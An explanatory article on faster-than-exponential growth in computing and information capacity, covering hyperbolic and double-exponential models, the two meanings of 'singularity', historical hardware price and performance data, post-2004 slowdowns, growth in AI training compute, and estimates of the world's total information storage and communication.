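# Hyperexponential growth of information processing and the merger of humans with machines

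## What faster-than-exponential growth means

Hyperexponential growth is growth whose percentage rate rises over time, so each doubling takes less time than the last and the quantity eventually overtakes anything that grows exponentially. Researchers have used the idea to describe, for example, the speed of calculating machines since the nineteenth century and the size of the world economy over thousands of years. Some writers extend such curves to a time when machines do most of the world's information processing, and expect people to respond by merging with the machines through brain implants or constant reliance on software.

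Discussions of faster-than-exponential growth tend to confuse three questions: whether growth has accelerated, whether it will keep accelerating, and what people should do about it. The first is a matter of records and measurement. The second depends on causes and limits, and a good fit to past data does not settle it. The third is a different kind of question from the other two. All three require a little mathematics, starting with ordinary exponential growth.

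### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year, so its doubling time stays constant. The usual example in computing is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that rate, the number grows 32-fold in ten years and 1,024-fold in twenty.

On an ordinary chart, a quantity that grows exponentially looks flat for most of its history and then shoots up near the right-hand edge, wherever the chart ends, so the chart is nearly useless for judging whether growth has sped up. A logarithmic chart gives every multiplication by the same factor the same height, so the step from 1 to 10 takes as much room as the step from 10 to 100. A constant growth rate therefore appears as a straight line. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) points this out about the graph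 that Gordon Moore drew in 1965 from a handful of data points.

The slope of the line is the growth rate. If the line bends downward, growth is slowing in percentage terms, even where the amount added each year is still getting larger. If it bends upward, the percentage rate is rising and the doubling time is shrinking, which is all that "hyperexponential" means. Many authors write "superexponential" for the same thing, and some use both words. (The hyperexponential distribution in probability theory is unrelated. It is a mixture of several exponential distributions and describes random quantities such as waiting times.)

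### One equation and its three cases

A single equation covers a good deal of the territory:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the quantity, dA/dt is the amount it gains per unit of time, k is a positive constant that scales the growth, and r measures how strongly growth depends on A. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1). The exponent r−1 determines whether this rate rises, falls or stays constant as A grows.

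- If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A gets bigger. With r = 0 the quantity gains the same amount every year; with r = 1/2 it ends up growing like the square of time. Growth never stops, but any exponential leaves it behind.
- If r equals 1, the growth rate is k whatever the size of A. This is exponential growth.
- If r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A. This is hyperbolic growth, and starting from A = 1 the solution is A = (1 − t/T)^(−1/(r−1)), where T = 1/(k(r−1)). At time T the bracket reaches zero and A becomes infinite.

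Mathematicians call T a finite-time singularity. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by the same factor, 2^(r−1), so each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. With r = 2, the fraction is one half. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. The same happens for any r above 1, even 1.01, but T is later when r is closer to 1.

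No physical quantity becomes infinite, and some economists have rejected this case for that reason. *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg's 2010 survey of growth models, discusses a paper that set two conditions for any plausible law of knowledge growth. Knowledge must not become infinite at a finite date, and it must not start from nothing at a finite date in the past. Only r = 1 meets both conditions. Sandberg objects that a simplified model doesn't have to hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also has infinities, which mark the limit of its range but don't prevent its use elsewhere. This seems right, because a hyperbola can describe a few centuries very well and still be certain to fail before T. The formula doesn't show whether growth will then level off, settle into an ordinary exponential, or collapse.

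Hyperexponential growth can also be double exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself rises exponentially, for instance by doubling every decade. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" proposes this pattern. The quantity becomes enormous but stays finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by a fixed factor, but in double exponential growth it adds a fixed amount. Successive doubling times therefore shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and the sum of that series grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings cannot fit into a finite time.

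A small change in the growth rate can turn one into the other. Sandberg gives two examples from models that the roboticist Hans Moravec explored. If the growth rate is 1 + log A, the quantity A grows double-exponentially but stays finite at every date. Squaring the logarithm, so that the rate is 1 + (log A)², makes A reach infinity in finite time. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, the economists Trammell and Korinek call a growth rate that rises without bound over time a "Type I" growth explosion, and infinite output in finite time a "Type II" explosion.

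S-curves belong to the same family of formulas. The standard one, the logistic curve, follows dA/dt = cA(K − A), where c is a constant and K is a ceiling. While A is much smaller than K, the relative growth rate is close to cK and the curve is almost exactly exponential. The rate then falls toward zero as A approaches K. A single logistic curve never bends upward on a logarithmic chart, but the sum of several successive ones, each steeper than the last, can.

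### Three quantities that start out alike

Suppose three quantities all start at 1 and initially grow at a rate that would double them in 2 years. The exponential keeps that rate permanently. The double exponential's growth rate doubles every decade, so its formula is exp(5(2^(t/10) − 1)). The hyperbola is (1 − t/25)^(−8.66), which is the equation above with r at about 1.115, only slightly more than the exponential's r of 1.

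| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | 84 |
| 15 | 181 | 9,300 | 2,800 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 3.3 million | 1.1 million |
| 24 | 4,096 | 1.9 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| 25 | 5,793 | 13 billion | infinite |

By year 15 the exponential curve is already off by a factor of ten or more, and anyone with decent records could tell that growth had accelerated. The other two curves are much harder to tell apart. For more than 21 years, the one heading for infinity is the lower of the two.

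Telling the two curves apart is harder than the table suggests, because anyone fitting real data can also choose the parameters. If the growth rate of the double exponential doubles every 13 years instead of every 10, the curve passes through 7.3, 97 and 2,900 in years 5, 10 and 15, where the hyperbola has 6.9, 84 and 2,800. Few historical estimates are good enough to distinguish those two series. Yet in year 25 this double exponential is about 76 million, and the hyperbola has no value.

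*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) fitted a hyperbola, a double exponential and a pair of joined exponentials to six long series on computing, storage and data transmission. The fitted curves almost coincided over the years with data and diverged widely beyond them. The joined exponentials describe a different history, in which growth holds one steady rate until a break and another steady rate after it. On a logarithmic chart this appears as two straight lines meeting at a kink, which is hard to tell from a smooth bend when data are sparse. The joined exponentials also give a different forecast, because nothing in them implies that the rate will rise again.

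A hyperbola becomes a straight line on a chart whose horizontal axis counts the years remaining until the singularity and spaces 1,000, 100 and 10 years equally. The vertical axis is logarithmic, as before. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) uses such a chart for the world economy. For the hyperbola in the table, every tenfold cut in the time remaining multiplies the quantity by about 460 million, so the points fall on a line. One has to pick the date of the singularity before drawing the chart. Roodman's date, 2047, came from a model he had fitted to the same data, so the straightness of the line is partly built in. Extrapolating such a line can go badly wrong, as with the half-joking 1960 forecast by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues of an infinite human population on 13 November 2026.

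### What is growing

A growth law says nothing until someone names the quantity, and "computing power" can refer to at least four.

One measure is the performance of the best machine in existence. Nagy and colleagues use this measure and keep a data point only if no earlier one beats it, so they don't have to track every technology, which would be hopeless for the nineteenth century. The resulting series can never fall, and it doesn't measure how many such machines anyone built. Our World in Data uses the same kind of measure when it charts the largest supercomputer of each year.

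A government can set a performance record by spending more, even if performance per dollar does not improve. Nagy and colleagues therefore examine cost-based measures as well as calculations per second, bandwidth and storage per unit of volume.

Total installed capacity, meaning the combined capacity of all working machines, grows through both better technology and more spending. If performance per dollar doubles every 2 years and spending doubles every 4, the capacity that people buy each year doubles every 16 months. If spending starts to grow faster, the growth rate of total capacity rises even though the technology is improving at the same rate. The total's growth rate can also rise when each kind of machine grows at a constant rate. Suppose 100 units of an old kind of machine double every ten years, while 1 unit of a new kind doubles every year. In the first year the total grows by about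 8 percent. Later, when the new kind makes up nearly all of the total, the total doubles about once a year and its growth is close to exponential again.

Converting one of these measures to another requires an extra assumption, which authors do not always state. *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on research goals for information technology, uses Moore's law with a doubling time of 18 months to infer that people will build as much new storage in the next 18 months as in all of history before then. But Moore's law describes how much fits on a chip, so the inference holds if factories make a steady number of devices each year and fails if sales drop.

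Finally, output is the scientific results, goods and services that people get from the machines. The same paper reports that while the hardware doubled every 18 months, the field's research literature grew by about 15 percent a year, doubling every five years. Over a decade, the hardware grew roughly a hundredfold and the literature fourfold. Counting papers is a crude way to measure science, but a gap that large is a reason not to infer the growth of output from the growth of hardware. Scores on tests of machine ability are also hard to interpret, because the shape of their curve depends on the scale the testers chose.

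### Two meanings of "singularity"

Because of the shared word, people often confuse the finite-time singularity, which is a property of a formula, with the technological singularity, a predicted event after which machine intelligence outruns human understanding or control. The two ideas have separate origins.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last thing people had to invent, provided it was "docile enough to tell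 us how to keep it under control", a condition that quotations often omit.

Good was answering people who saw no point in the project, such as B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that it is easier to construct human brains by the usual method than to build a machine with a man's intelligence. Good accepted that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that, once one could be built, twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent machine. He considered it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He also believed that human survival depended on building one early, though he granted that its value to the world might be negative.

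The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, later used "the Singularity" for the creation of intelligence greater than human, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He listed four ways to get there: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge noted that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled an earlier conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology and "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity.

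None of this requires a quantity to become infinite. Vinge's essay contains no quantitative model, as Sandberg notes, and Good's argument does not specify r. A machine's ability to design a better one does not determine how much better the new machine will be or how long the design will take. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column in World Commerce Review, illustrates this with a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which a machine's capability contributes to its own improvement. Growth fades toward zero if each gain is harder to achieve than the last, but capability becomes infinite in finite time if returns are increasing. Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong, because the explosion requires an assumption about returns that he did not supply.

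Either kind of singularity can appear without the other. Sandberg describes a case in which machine intelligence improves by the same amount every year and still passes the human level, perhaps abruptly to people who had ignored the weaker machines. That would be a technological singularity in Vinge's sense with r = 0. Conversely, a hyperbola can fit centuries of population figures in which machine intelligence played no part. Sandberg, who counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, finds few if any authors who think literally infinite progress plausible, and complains that critics have nonetheless dismissed the whole idea as unphysical because of the word "singularity". The opposite mistake, which is as easy to make, is to take the date at which a fitted curve goes to infinity as the date at which machines will overtake people.

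## Computing hardware since the nineteenth century

Modern computers calculate trillions of times faster than a clerk with a pencil. Over a century and a half, either a constant percentage growth rate or a rising one could have produced that increase. Nagy and colleagues tested six data series to distinguish between the two, and found faster-than-exponential growth in all of them. The finding is sound for the record as a whole, but it does not establish whether the growth rate rose gradually or jumped. The record also ends just as improvement in several kinds of hardware was starting to slow.

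### Six records of the best machines

The data come from a collection that Koh and Magee published in 2006. They grouped machines by whether they store information, move it, or transform it by calculating, regardless of how the machines work. Each function has one measure of raw performance and one of performance per dollar, in 2004 prices. Raw storage performance is the amount of data per unit of volume, and the machines range from punch cards through magnetic tape and magnetic disks to optical disks. Raw transmission performance is measured in kilobits per second, first through single cables, then through coaxial and optical ones. Raw calculating performance is measured in millions of instructions per second, and the machines range from mechanical calculators to those built with vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century.

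Grouping technologies by function lets a series continue when one technology replaces another. Moore's law describes transistor counts, so it cannot be applied to 1900, but a mechanical adding machine and a microprocessor can be compared by the rate at which they carry out instructions. Because the series include only record-breaking machines, a stall in the last few years of the data would not show.

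### Fitting a curve that can bend

Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each measure, which amounts to assuming a constant growth rate. A fit of this kind also assumes that the errors, meaning the gaps between the data points and the line, are independent of one another. When Nagy and colleagues examined the errors, both assumptions failed. They replaced the exponential with a more flexible formula:

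y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is the performance measure, t is the date, α and β set the level and the pace, and λ (lambda) sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the formula turns into the ordinary exponential, exp(α + βt). A positive λ gives growth slower than exponential, and a negative λ gives a hyperbola. This is the equation dA/dt = kA^r again, with r = 1 − λ and k = β. In this form, one can test whether growth is exponential by checking whether the data are compatible with λ = 0.

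In this family of curves, the doubling time changes by 0.693λ years each year. The hyperbola in the earlier table, for example, has a λ of about −0.115. Its doubling time starts at 2 years, shrinks by 0.08 years (about a month) each year, and reaches zero in year 25. In general, the singularity falls at t = −(α + 1/λ)/β.

Nagy and colleagues also changed how they modeled the errors, letting the correlation between two errors fade exponentially with the number of years between them. If one record-breaking machine lies well above the trend, the next one probably will too, since it has to beat the first, so the two points are weaker evidence than two independent ones. This change makes the test stricter, which is necessary because a long run of related errors can look like a bend in the curve.

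Separate fits to the six series all gave estimates of λ below zero, with 95 percent confidence intervals that excluded zero. A single exponential therefore does not describe any of the six records, whether of raw performance or performance per dollar.

Each fitted curve also has its own singularity date. Nagy and colleagues calculated these dates with their standard errors, and judged the uncertainties "much too large to enable any meaningful timing". The dates are sensitive to how fast the doubling time shrinks. A doubling time of 2 years reaches zero in 25 years if it shrinks by 0.08 years annually, in 40 years if it shrinks by 0.05, and in about 18 years if it shrinks by 0.11. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) notes that the date given by hyperbolic fits in general can move a long way with the choice of the last observation.

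Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition (extended abstract)*, argued that such a date is still informative because a hyperbolic trend is unsustainable. They complained that Kurzweil had derived hyperbolic solutions and then dismissed them because infinite knowledge was hard to imagine. The complaint seems fair, but their argument that the trend is unsustainable depends on its being hyperbolic, and their data do not establish that.

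### Three curves and no clear winner

Nagy and colleagues compared the hyperbola with Kurzweil's double exponential and with a two-piece exponential, which joins two exponentials at a break. They let the fitting procedure choose the date of the break because, as the investor Steve Jurvetson had warned them, a person who divides the data by eye can support almost any story.

A formula with more parameters (adjustable numbers) nearly always fits better, so the curves were scored with the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty for each parameter. The score is the number of parameters times the logarithm of the number of data points, minus twice the log likelihood (a measure of how probable the data are if the formula is right). A lower score is better. The simple exponential has four parameters, two of which describe the errors. The hyperbola and the double exponential have five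 each, and the two-piece exponential has six.

Despite its heavier penalty, the two-piece exponential beat the hyperbola in five of the six series, all but raw bandwidth. The hyperbola beat the double exponential in four of the six. Nagy and colleagues considered the margins much too small to rank the three. Only the simple exponential was clearly worse. A separate test, which compared its likelihood with that of the two-piece exponential, rejected it in all six series.

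The data do not settle which curve is right, and neither does a theory of improvement that Nagy and colleagues sketched in an appendix, though it gives a reason to use this family of curves. The theory supposes that a new record requires many separate advances, so the record arrives when the last of them is ready. If the advances are numerous and sufficiently independent, a standard result in statistics implies that the date of the last one follows one of three types of probability distribution. With some assumptions about how costs add up across technologies, those distributions lead to exactly the formula above. The three types correspond to λ below zero, at zero and above zero, so the theory is equally compatible with acceleration, steady growth and slowing down.

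Nagy and colleagues had a different objection to the two-piece exponential. They considered it a poor basis for forecasts because, if the data can have two trends, a third could start next year. This is a good objection, but the formula is more credible as an account of the past, since the history of computing includes an event that could well have caused a break.

### The break around 1944

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gathered prices and speeds for 253 computing devices and found a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War. He measured computing power relative to a person who, with pencil and paper, adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80. Before the war, the best machines had 10 to 100 times that person's computing power. These figures may be slightly too high. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a champion abacus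 user from the Japanese postal ministry beat the US Army's most expert electric calculator operator in Japan in four of five events. The abacus user added fifty numbers in 75 seconds on average, against 120 for the calculator.

Nordhaus then estimated how fast the inflation-adjusted price of computing power fell in each period. The rates below are continuously compounded, so a decline of 69 percent a year means a dollar buys twice as much computing each year. The doubling times follow from the rates.

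| Period | Fall in price per year | Doubling time of computing power per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over 100 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years |

The best-fitting date for the break was 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well. The rate of improvement before it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A cruder comparison of typical devices from successive periods puts pre-war gains at around 3 percent a year, probably close to the average for the whole economy. Either way, computing went from an ordinary industry to the fastest-improving one on record within about a decade.

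The time in the last column falls sharply in 1945, at the switch from mechanical calculators to electronic machines, and then lengthens for forty years. It drops again in 1985 and lengthens slightly after that. If growth had accelerated smoothly, the time would have shortened with each row. The drops in 1945 and 1985 are too large to be statistical error, but most of the other changes between neighbouring decades are within its range. Nordhaus could not explain the slower growth in the 1960s and 1970s.

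The jump in 1945 fits the two-piece reading because engineers found a much better way to calculate, and the growth rate moved to a new level. Hyperbolic growth would need something that continually raised the rate. The jump in 1985 complicates the two-piece reading because it adds a second increase, and it occurred within a single technology. Nordhaus points out that the gains of the three decades before he wrote came from improving machines with the same basic architecture, built around descendants of a 1971 Intel microprocessor. Still, two jumps in a century and a half are too few to establish a law.

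*What Next?* illustrates how much the choice of break dates can matter. It divides a similar record into three eras and reports that performance per dollar doubled every 7 years from 1890 to 1960, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after that. The first figure is consistent with Nordhaus, although it seems to imply solid progress in the mechanical era. Averaging the rates in the table above over the years 1890 to 1960 also gives a doubling time of almost exactly 7 years, but nearly all the growth came in the last fifteen years. Moving the break from 1944 to 1960 averages half a century of near-stagnation with the rapid growth that followed, which makes the whole record look much more like a smooth acceleration.

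Nordhaus measured the earliest machines by addition times, the mid-century ones by formulas combining speed and memory, and the latest by standard test programs. Chaining these measures into one index could have created the break. As a check, the economist Ray Fair had an ordinary personal computer perform 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with a pencil by this direct measure and 410 billion times by the chained index, which is close for a comparison spanning more than a century.

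The quality of the pre-war data is a bigger problem. Nordhaus had data on 32 technologies from before 1940, of which 12 had reasonably reliable prices and speeds, and estimates for the same early machine could differ by a factor of three. Spread over fifty years, an error of that size shifts the growth rate by about 2 percentage points a year, which is too little to explain a jump from roughly zero to 45 percent. But whether growth accelerated gradually or suddenly depends mainly on what happened between about 1900 and 1940, the years with the worst data. The two main studies are also a weaker check on each other than one would like, because Nordhaus and Koh and Magee both built on data that Moravec had gathered, according to AI Impacts' *computing hardware performance data collections*, a list by a research group that studies the future of AI.

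### What slowed after 2004

For decades, until about 2004, a smaller transistor used proportionally less power, so a chip of a given size drew about the same power however many transistors it held. This relationship, called Dennard scaling, ended at about the time Koh and Magee published their collection. Faster chips then ran too hot, and clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes each second, stopped rising exponentially. Manufacturers began putting several processors, or "cores", on one chip instead.

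Two studies have followed the hardware past that point. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Rieber, 2014) examined several measures separately, partly to correct the impression that everything in information technology grows exponentially. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's work to 2022.

| Measure | Course | Followed by |
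|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Still exponential in 2014, with signs of slowing by 2023 | Rieber; Coyle and Hampton |
| Clock speed | Exponential growth ended in 2004 | Rieber |
| Speed on a single task | Slower improvement from about 2005 | Coyle and Hampton |
| Tasks completed in a given time | Steady improvement until about 2015, then slower | Coyle and Hampton |
| Calculations per dollar | Steady growth to 2014, with slower improvement since the mid-2010s | Rieber; Coyle and Hampton |
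| Main memory per dollar | Slower growth after about two decades of steady doubling | Rieber |
| Hard-disk storage per dollar | Setback in 2011, little progress by 2014 | Rieber |

Growth did not accelerate on any of these measures. Hyperbolic growth requires the doubling time to keep shrinking, so even the measures with a steady doubling time did not grow hyperbolically.

The gap between the two processor measures comes from the extra cores. Four cores can finish four separate jobs in the time one core takes to finish one, but they do little to speed up a single job whose steps must happen in order. Coyle and Hampton used scores from SPEC, an industry benchmark based on real applications, which reports the two kinds of performance separately. They chose 2005 and 2015 in advance as the years when the growth rate could change, so the second date is approximate. The benchmark also mostly covers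 powerful servers rather than laptops or phones. By their measures, processor performance rose roughly a hundredfold after 2000, with a doubling time of a little over three years.

Computing power first outpaced Moore's law and then fell behind it. From 1982 to 2001, according to Nordhaus, computing power grew 18 percentage points a year faster than the law implied. Designers were getting more performance from each transistor as well as fitting in more of them. In Coyle and Hampton's data, which start in 1998, performance lags behind a two-year doubling of transistors throughout. Moore's law itself never described accelerating growth. Gordon Moore forecast a doubling every year in 1965, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Growth in transistor counts therefore can't explain why the long-run records bend upward. They bend because growth was faster in the electronic era than before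 it, and faster still after 1985.

Memory chip capacity has taken progressively longer to double. For about twenty years, manufacturers quadrupled the capacity of the standard chip every three years, which is a doubling every 18 months. From 1998 a doubling took two years, and the one after 2006 took four. The cost per gigabyte of hard disks fell exponentially for about thirty years, until floods in Thailand wrecked several factories in October 2011. Prices then rose, and Rieber found them still comparatively flat in 2014. Some online storage companies had set their prices on the assumption that the old trend would continue, and struggled to honour them.

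People can take a while to notice that a trend has ended. In 2007, Nordhaus saw "no slackening of innovation" in computing. Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* charts clock speeds to 2016, using a 2002 industry forecast for the later values. The trend had already broken by the time the book came out, and actual speeds ended up far below the forecast.

### Price per calculation and chips for AI

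People who expect acceleration to continue usually prefer to measure calculations per dollar. This is reasonable, since most buyers care about how much computing they get for their money and very little about clock speeds. Rieber extended Koh and Magee's series for this measure with newer processors, adjusted it for inflation, and found that it was still rising exponentially. Coyle and Hampton also included graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations at once, and computing that companies rent over the internet. On this broader measure, the cost of computation kept falling quickly until the mid-2010s, after which the decline slowed. Data on ordinary processors alone would therefore understate progress in the decade after 2005.

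A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, added a current graphics card to Kurzweil's chart of calculations per dollar since 1900 and fitted a double exponential to the points by eye. On that curve, the doubling time in 2023 should have been 0.93 years, but the post acknowledges that recent analyses of actual prices had found two to three years. It attributes the difference to the recent data covering only GPUs, which it places on the flattening part of their S-curve, and predicts that the next technology will bring prices back to the long-run curve. The post puts the gain by 2030 at about 10-fold if the recent exponential continues and about 1,000-fold if the double exponential does.

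The post argues that at any point in the past hundred years, an exponential forecast for the next decade or so would have been too low. A rough check against the table of Nordhaus's results supports this only in part. Someone who assumed at each break in the table that the last period's growth rate would continue would have forecast too little growth in 1945 and 1985, but too much in 1955, 1965, 1975 and 1995. The two underestimates were much larger than the overestimates, so exponential forecasts can be far too low, as the post claims, but they are not consistently so.

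Judging the fit by eye is also unreliable. Prices in Nordhaus's record fall by a factor of seven trillion, and a tenfold error looks small on a chart that spans nearly thirteen powers of ten. A curve can pass close to every point on such a chart while its slope at the right-hand edge, which matters most for a forecast, is wrong by a factor of two or three. That appears to have happened here. The post's author argues that a new technology will restore the trend, but that argument could excuse a slow period of any length. The author does acknowledge that the curve might stop working in 2023.

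Chips designed for AI add to the problem, because it is no longer clear what counts as one calculation. The post lists Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the time, at 1,979 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion with 8-bit numbers. A commenter objected that these figures are for special circuits that only multiply grids of numbers, and that they seem to include a shortcut for grids containing many zeros. The commenter put the chip's speed at general-purpose arithmetic at 51 or 67 trillion operations a second. The highest and lowest of these figures for the same chip differ by a factor of nearly 80, or more than six doublings.

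Much of the gain from special circuits and shorter numbers is real for training AI models, since training consists largely of multiplying matrices and tolerates low precision. But a chart that uses general-purpose figures for old machines and 8-bit figures for new ones will bend upward because of the change in measure, which has little to do with the price of calculation in general. The gain from shorter numbers is also limited, because designers can't keep halving the number of bits.

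### Better chips and bigger budgets

The computing used to train leading AI models has grown far faster than any series above. AI Impacts' *trend in compute used in training for headline ai results* includes an estimate from the late 2010s that it doubled every 3.43 months. The estimate counts the additions and multiplications used to train each model, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day, or about 10^20 operations.

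Doubling every 3.43 months means growing about 11-fold a year. If calculations per dollar double every two to three years, better and cheaper chips account for a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 a year. The remaining factor of 8 or 9 has to come from using more chips, running them for longer or using more of their capacity. Even if calculations per dollar had improved as fast as in Nordhaus's best decade, that would account for a factor of about 2.1, leaving a factor of more than 5 unexplained by better hardware. So most of the growth in this period came from developers' willingness to spend, and very little of it is evidence of how fast hardware improved.

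Supercomputers had already shown the same effect on a smaller scale. According to Nordhaus, the speed of the world's fastest machine rose by 87 percent a year between 1993 and 2006, faster than that of the smaller computers in the same study. The fastest machine in 2006 had 131,072 processors. Speed bought in this way was expensive, and an IBM supercomputer with a list price of $50 million in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of performance as a Dell personal computer in 2004. Two years of progress explain some of that gap, but not most of it. Koh and Magee's raw measure of calculation includes supercomputers and so has the same weakness. They also rejected an exponential fit for their per-dollar measure, which does not have this weakness, so the objection does not overturn the finding of past acceleration.

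Growth that depends on spending can't last as long as growth that depends on engineering. At 11-fold a year, the total grows more than 25 billion-fold in a decade. If costs rose in proportion to 8-fold annual growth in chip use, the successor to a $1 million training run would cost about $33 billion five years later.

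## The world's stored information and research output

Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, estimated the total capacities of all of humanity's devices between 1986 and 2007. These totals reflect how many machines people own, which the performance of a single record-breaking machine does not. All the totals grew, but at very different rates, and only some of the rates rose. Data on research output cover a longer period and show even less sign of steady acceleration.

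### Counting the world's devices

Hilbert and López took an inventory of 60 kinds of technology, from books, vinyl records and X-ray films to hard disks, televisions and the small processors inside microwave ovens. For each kind, they multiplied the number of devices in use by the performance of each, then added up the results. The figures came from more than 1,100 sources, including postal statistics and data on world paper production.

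The totals do not all measure the same thing, as Hilbert and López (2012) explain in *How to Measure the World’s Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information*. Nobody knows how full the world's disks and tapes are, so the storage total assumes that all of them are full. The computing total assumes that every machine runs all the time. For communication, the inventory counts actual traffic, which makes a large difference. If every internet connection in 2007 had run at its advertised speed day and night, the total would have been 13.6 zettabytes. Actual traffic was about 68 exabytes, or half a percent of that. (An exabyte is a billion gigabytes, and a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes.)

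Measurements of storage and communication also need an adjustment for compression, because the same film can take up very different amounts of disk space. Hilbert and López used Claude Shannon's 1948 definition of information, in which one bit halves the receiver's uncertainty. Content the receiver could have predicted adds no information under this definition, so they converted all content to the size it would have under the best compression available in 2007.

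Hilbert and López illustrate this with one megabyte of disk space filled with video. By 2007 the usual format compressed raw video to a sixtieth of its size, so a megabyte held sixty times as much video as in 1986, when video was uncompressed. They therefore count the megabyte in full for 2007, but as only a sixtieth of a megabyte for 1986. It counts as a third of a megabyte for 1993 and 0.45 for 2000.

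After this adjustment, the world could store 2.6 exabytes in 1986 and about 300 exabytes in 2007. Broadcasters delivered 1.9 zettabytes that year, and people exchanged 65 exabytes by telephone, internet and post. General-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions a second. Special-purpose processors, such as those for graphics, brought the total to about 2 × 10^20.

### Which totals accelerated

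Statistics on compression are so scarce that Hilbert and López estimated storage and communication for only four years, spaced seven years apart. That gives three periods of growth, which they considered the minimum for seeing the shape of a curve. *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by...* (Hilbert, 2014) gives the growth rate in each period. The doubling times below are calculated from the growth rates over all three periods combined.

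| Capacity | 1986–93 | 1993–2000 | 2000–07 | Whole period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 29% | 19% | 28% | 26% | 3.1 years |
| Broadcasting | 7.5% | 7.0% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 9.8 years |
| Telecommunication | 8% | 25% | 56% | 28% | 2.8 years |
| General-purpose computing | 47% | 82% | 56% | 61% | 1.5 years |
| Special-purpose computing | 70% | 87% | 101% | 86% | 1.1 years |

Telecommunication and special-purpose computing grew faster in each period than in the one before, but the other three did not. Broadcasting, which still carried well over 90% of all communicated information in 2007, grew about as fast as the world economy.

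Growth in the combined capacity of the two kinds of computing also accelerated, with capacity doubling every 17 months in the first period, every 13 in the second and every 12 in the third. Some of this acceleration came from faster-growing kinds of computing displacing general-purpose machines, whose share of the total fell from 41 percent in 1986 to 3 percent in 2007. Growth within the special-purpose category also sped up, mainly because graphics processors had overtaken slower-growing chips.

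Telecommunication accelerated because of two changes in technology. Phone networks went from 20 percent digital in 1986 to 98 percent in 2000, which allowed them to compress calls. Then broadband arrived, and the average raw capacity of a connection, which had hardly changed before 2000, grew by 23 percent a year afterwards.

The storage figures depend even more on the switch from analog to digital. Hilbert splits growth into the number of devices, the raw capacity of each and the compression of their contents. Between 2000 and 2007, the number of devices fell by 0.3 percent a year and average raw capacity by 6.9 percent, while better compression added 38 percent, so all the growth came from compression. Video cassettes hold a very large number of raw bits, and average raw capacity fell as people got rid of them. Without adjusting for compression, the world's storage would have seemed to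 decline by about 7 percent a year while digital storage was growing by 55 percent.

Digital storage alone grew nearly exponentially, by 59, 59 and 55 percent in the three periods. It overtook analog storage in 2002, according to USC Annenberg's *Ph.D. student calculates how much information is in the world*, and made up 94 percent of the total by 2007. The switch from analog to digital can happen only once, so any acceleration it caused should not be projected forward.

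### Newer totals

The complete inventory stops in 2007, and later figures either extend parts of it or count something else. Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016), in *Information in the Biosphere*, put digital storage at about 5 zettabytes in 2014. Reaching that figure from the 2007 total would require growth of almost 50 percent a year, but the same article gives the rate as 30 to 38 percent. Popular versions are even less reliable. UC Davis' *Our Cyborg Future*, a profile of Hilbert, converts the totals into piles of books reaching the Sun, but the number of piles increases 300-fold between 2007 and 2014, while the number of bytes grew about 16-fold.

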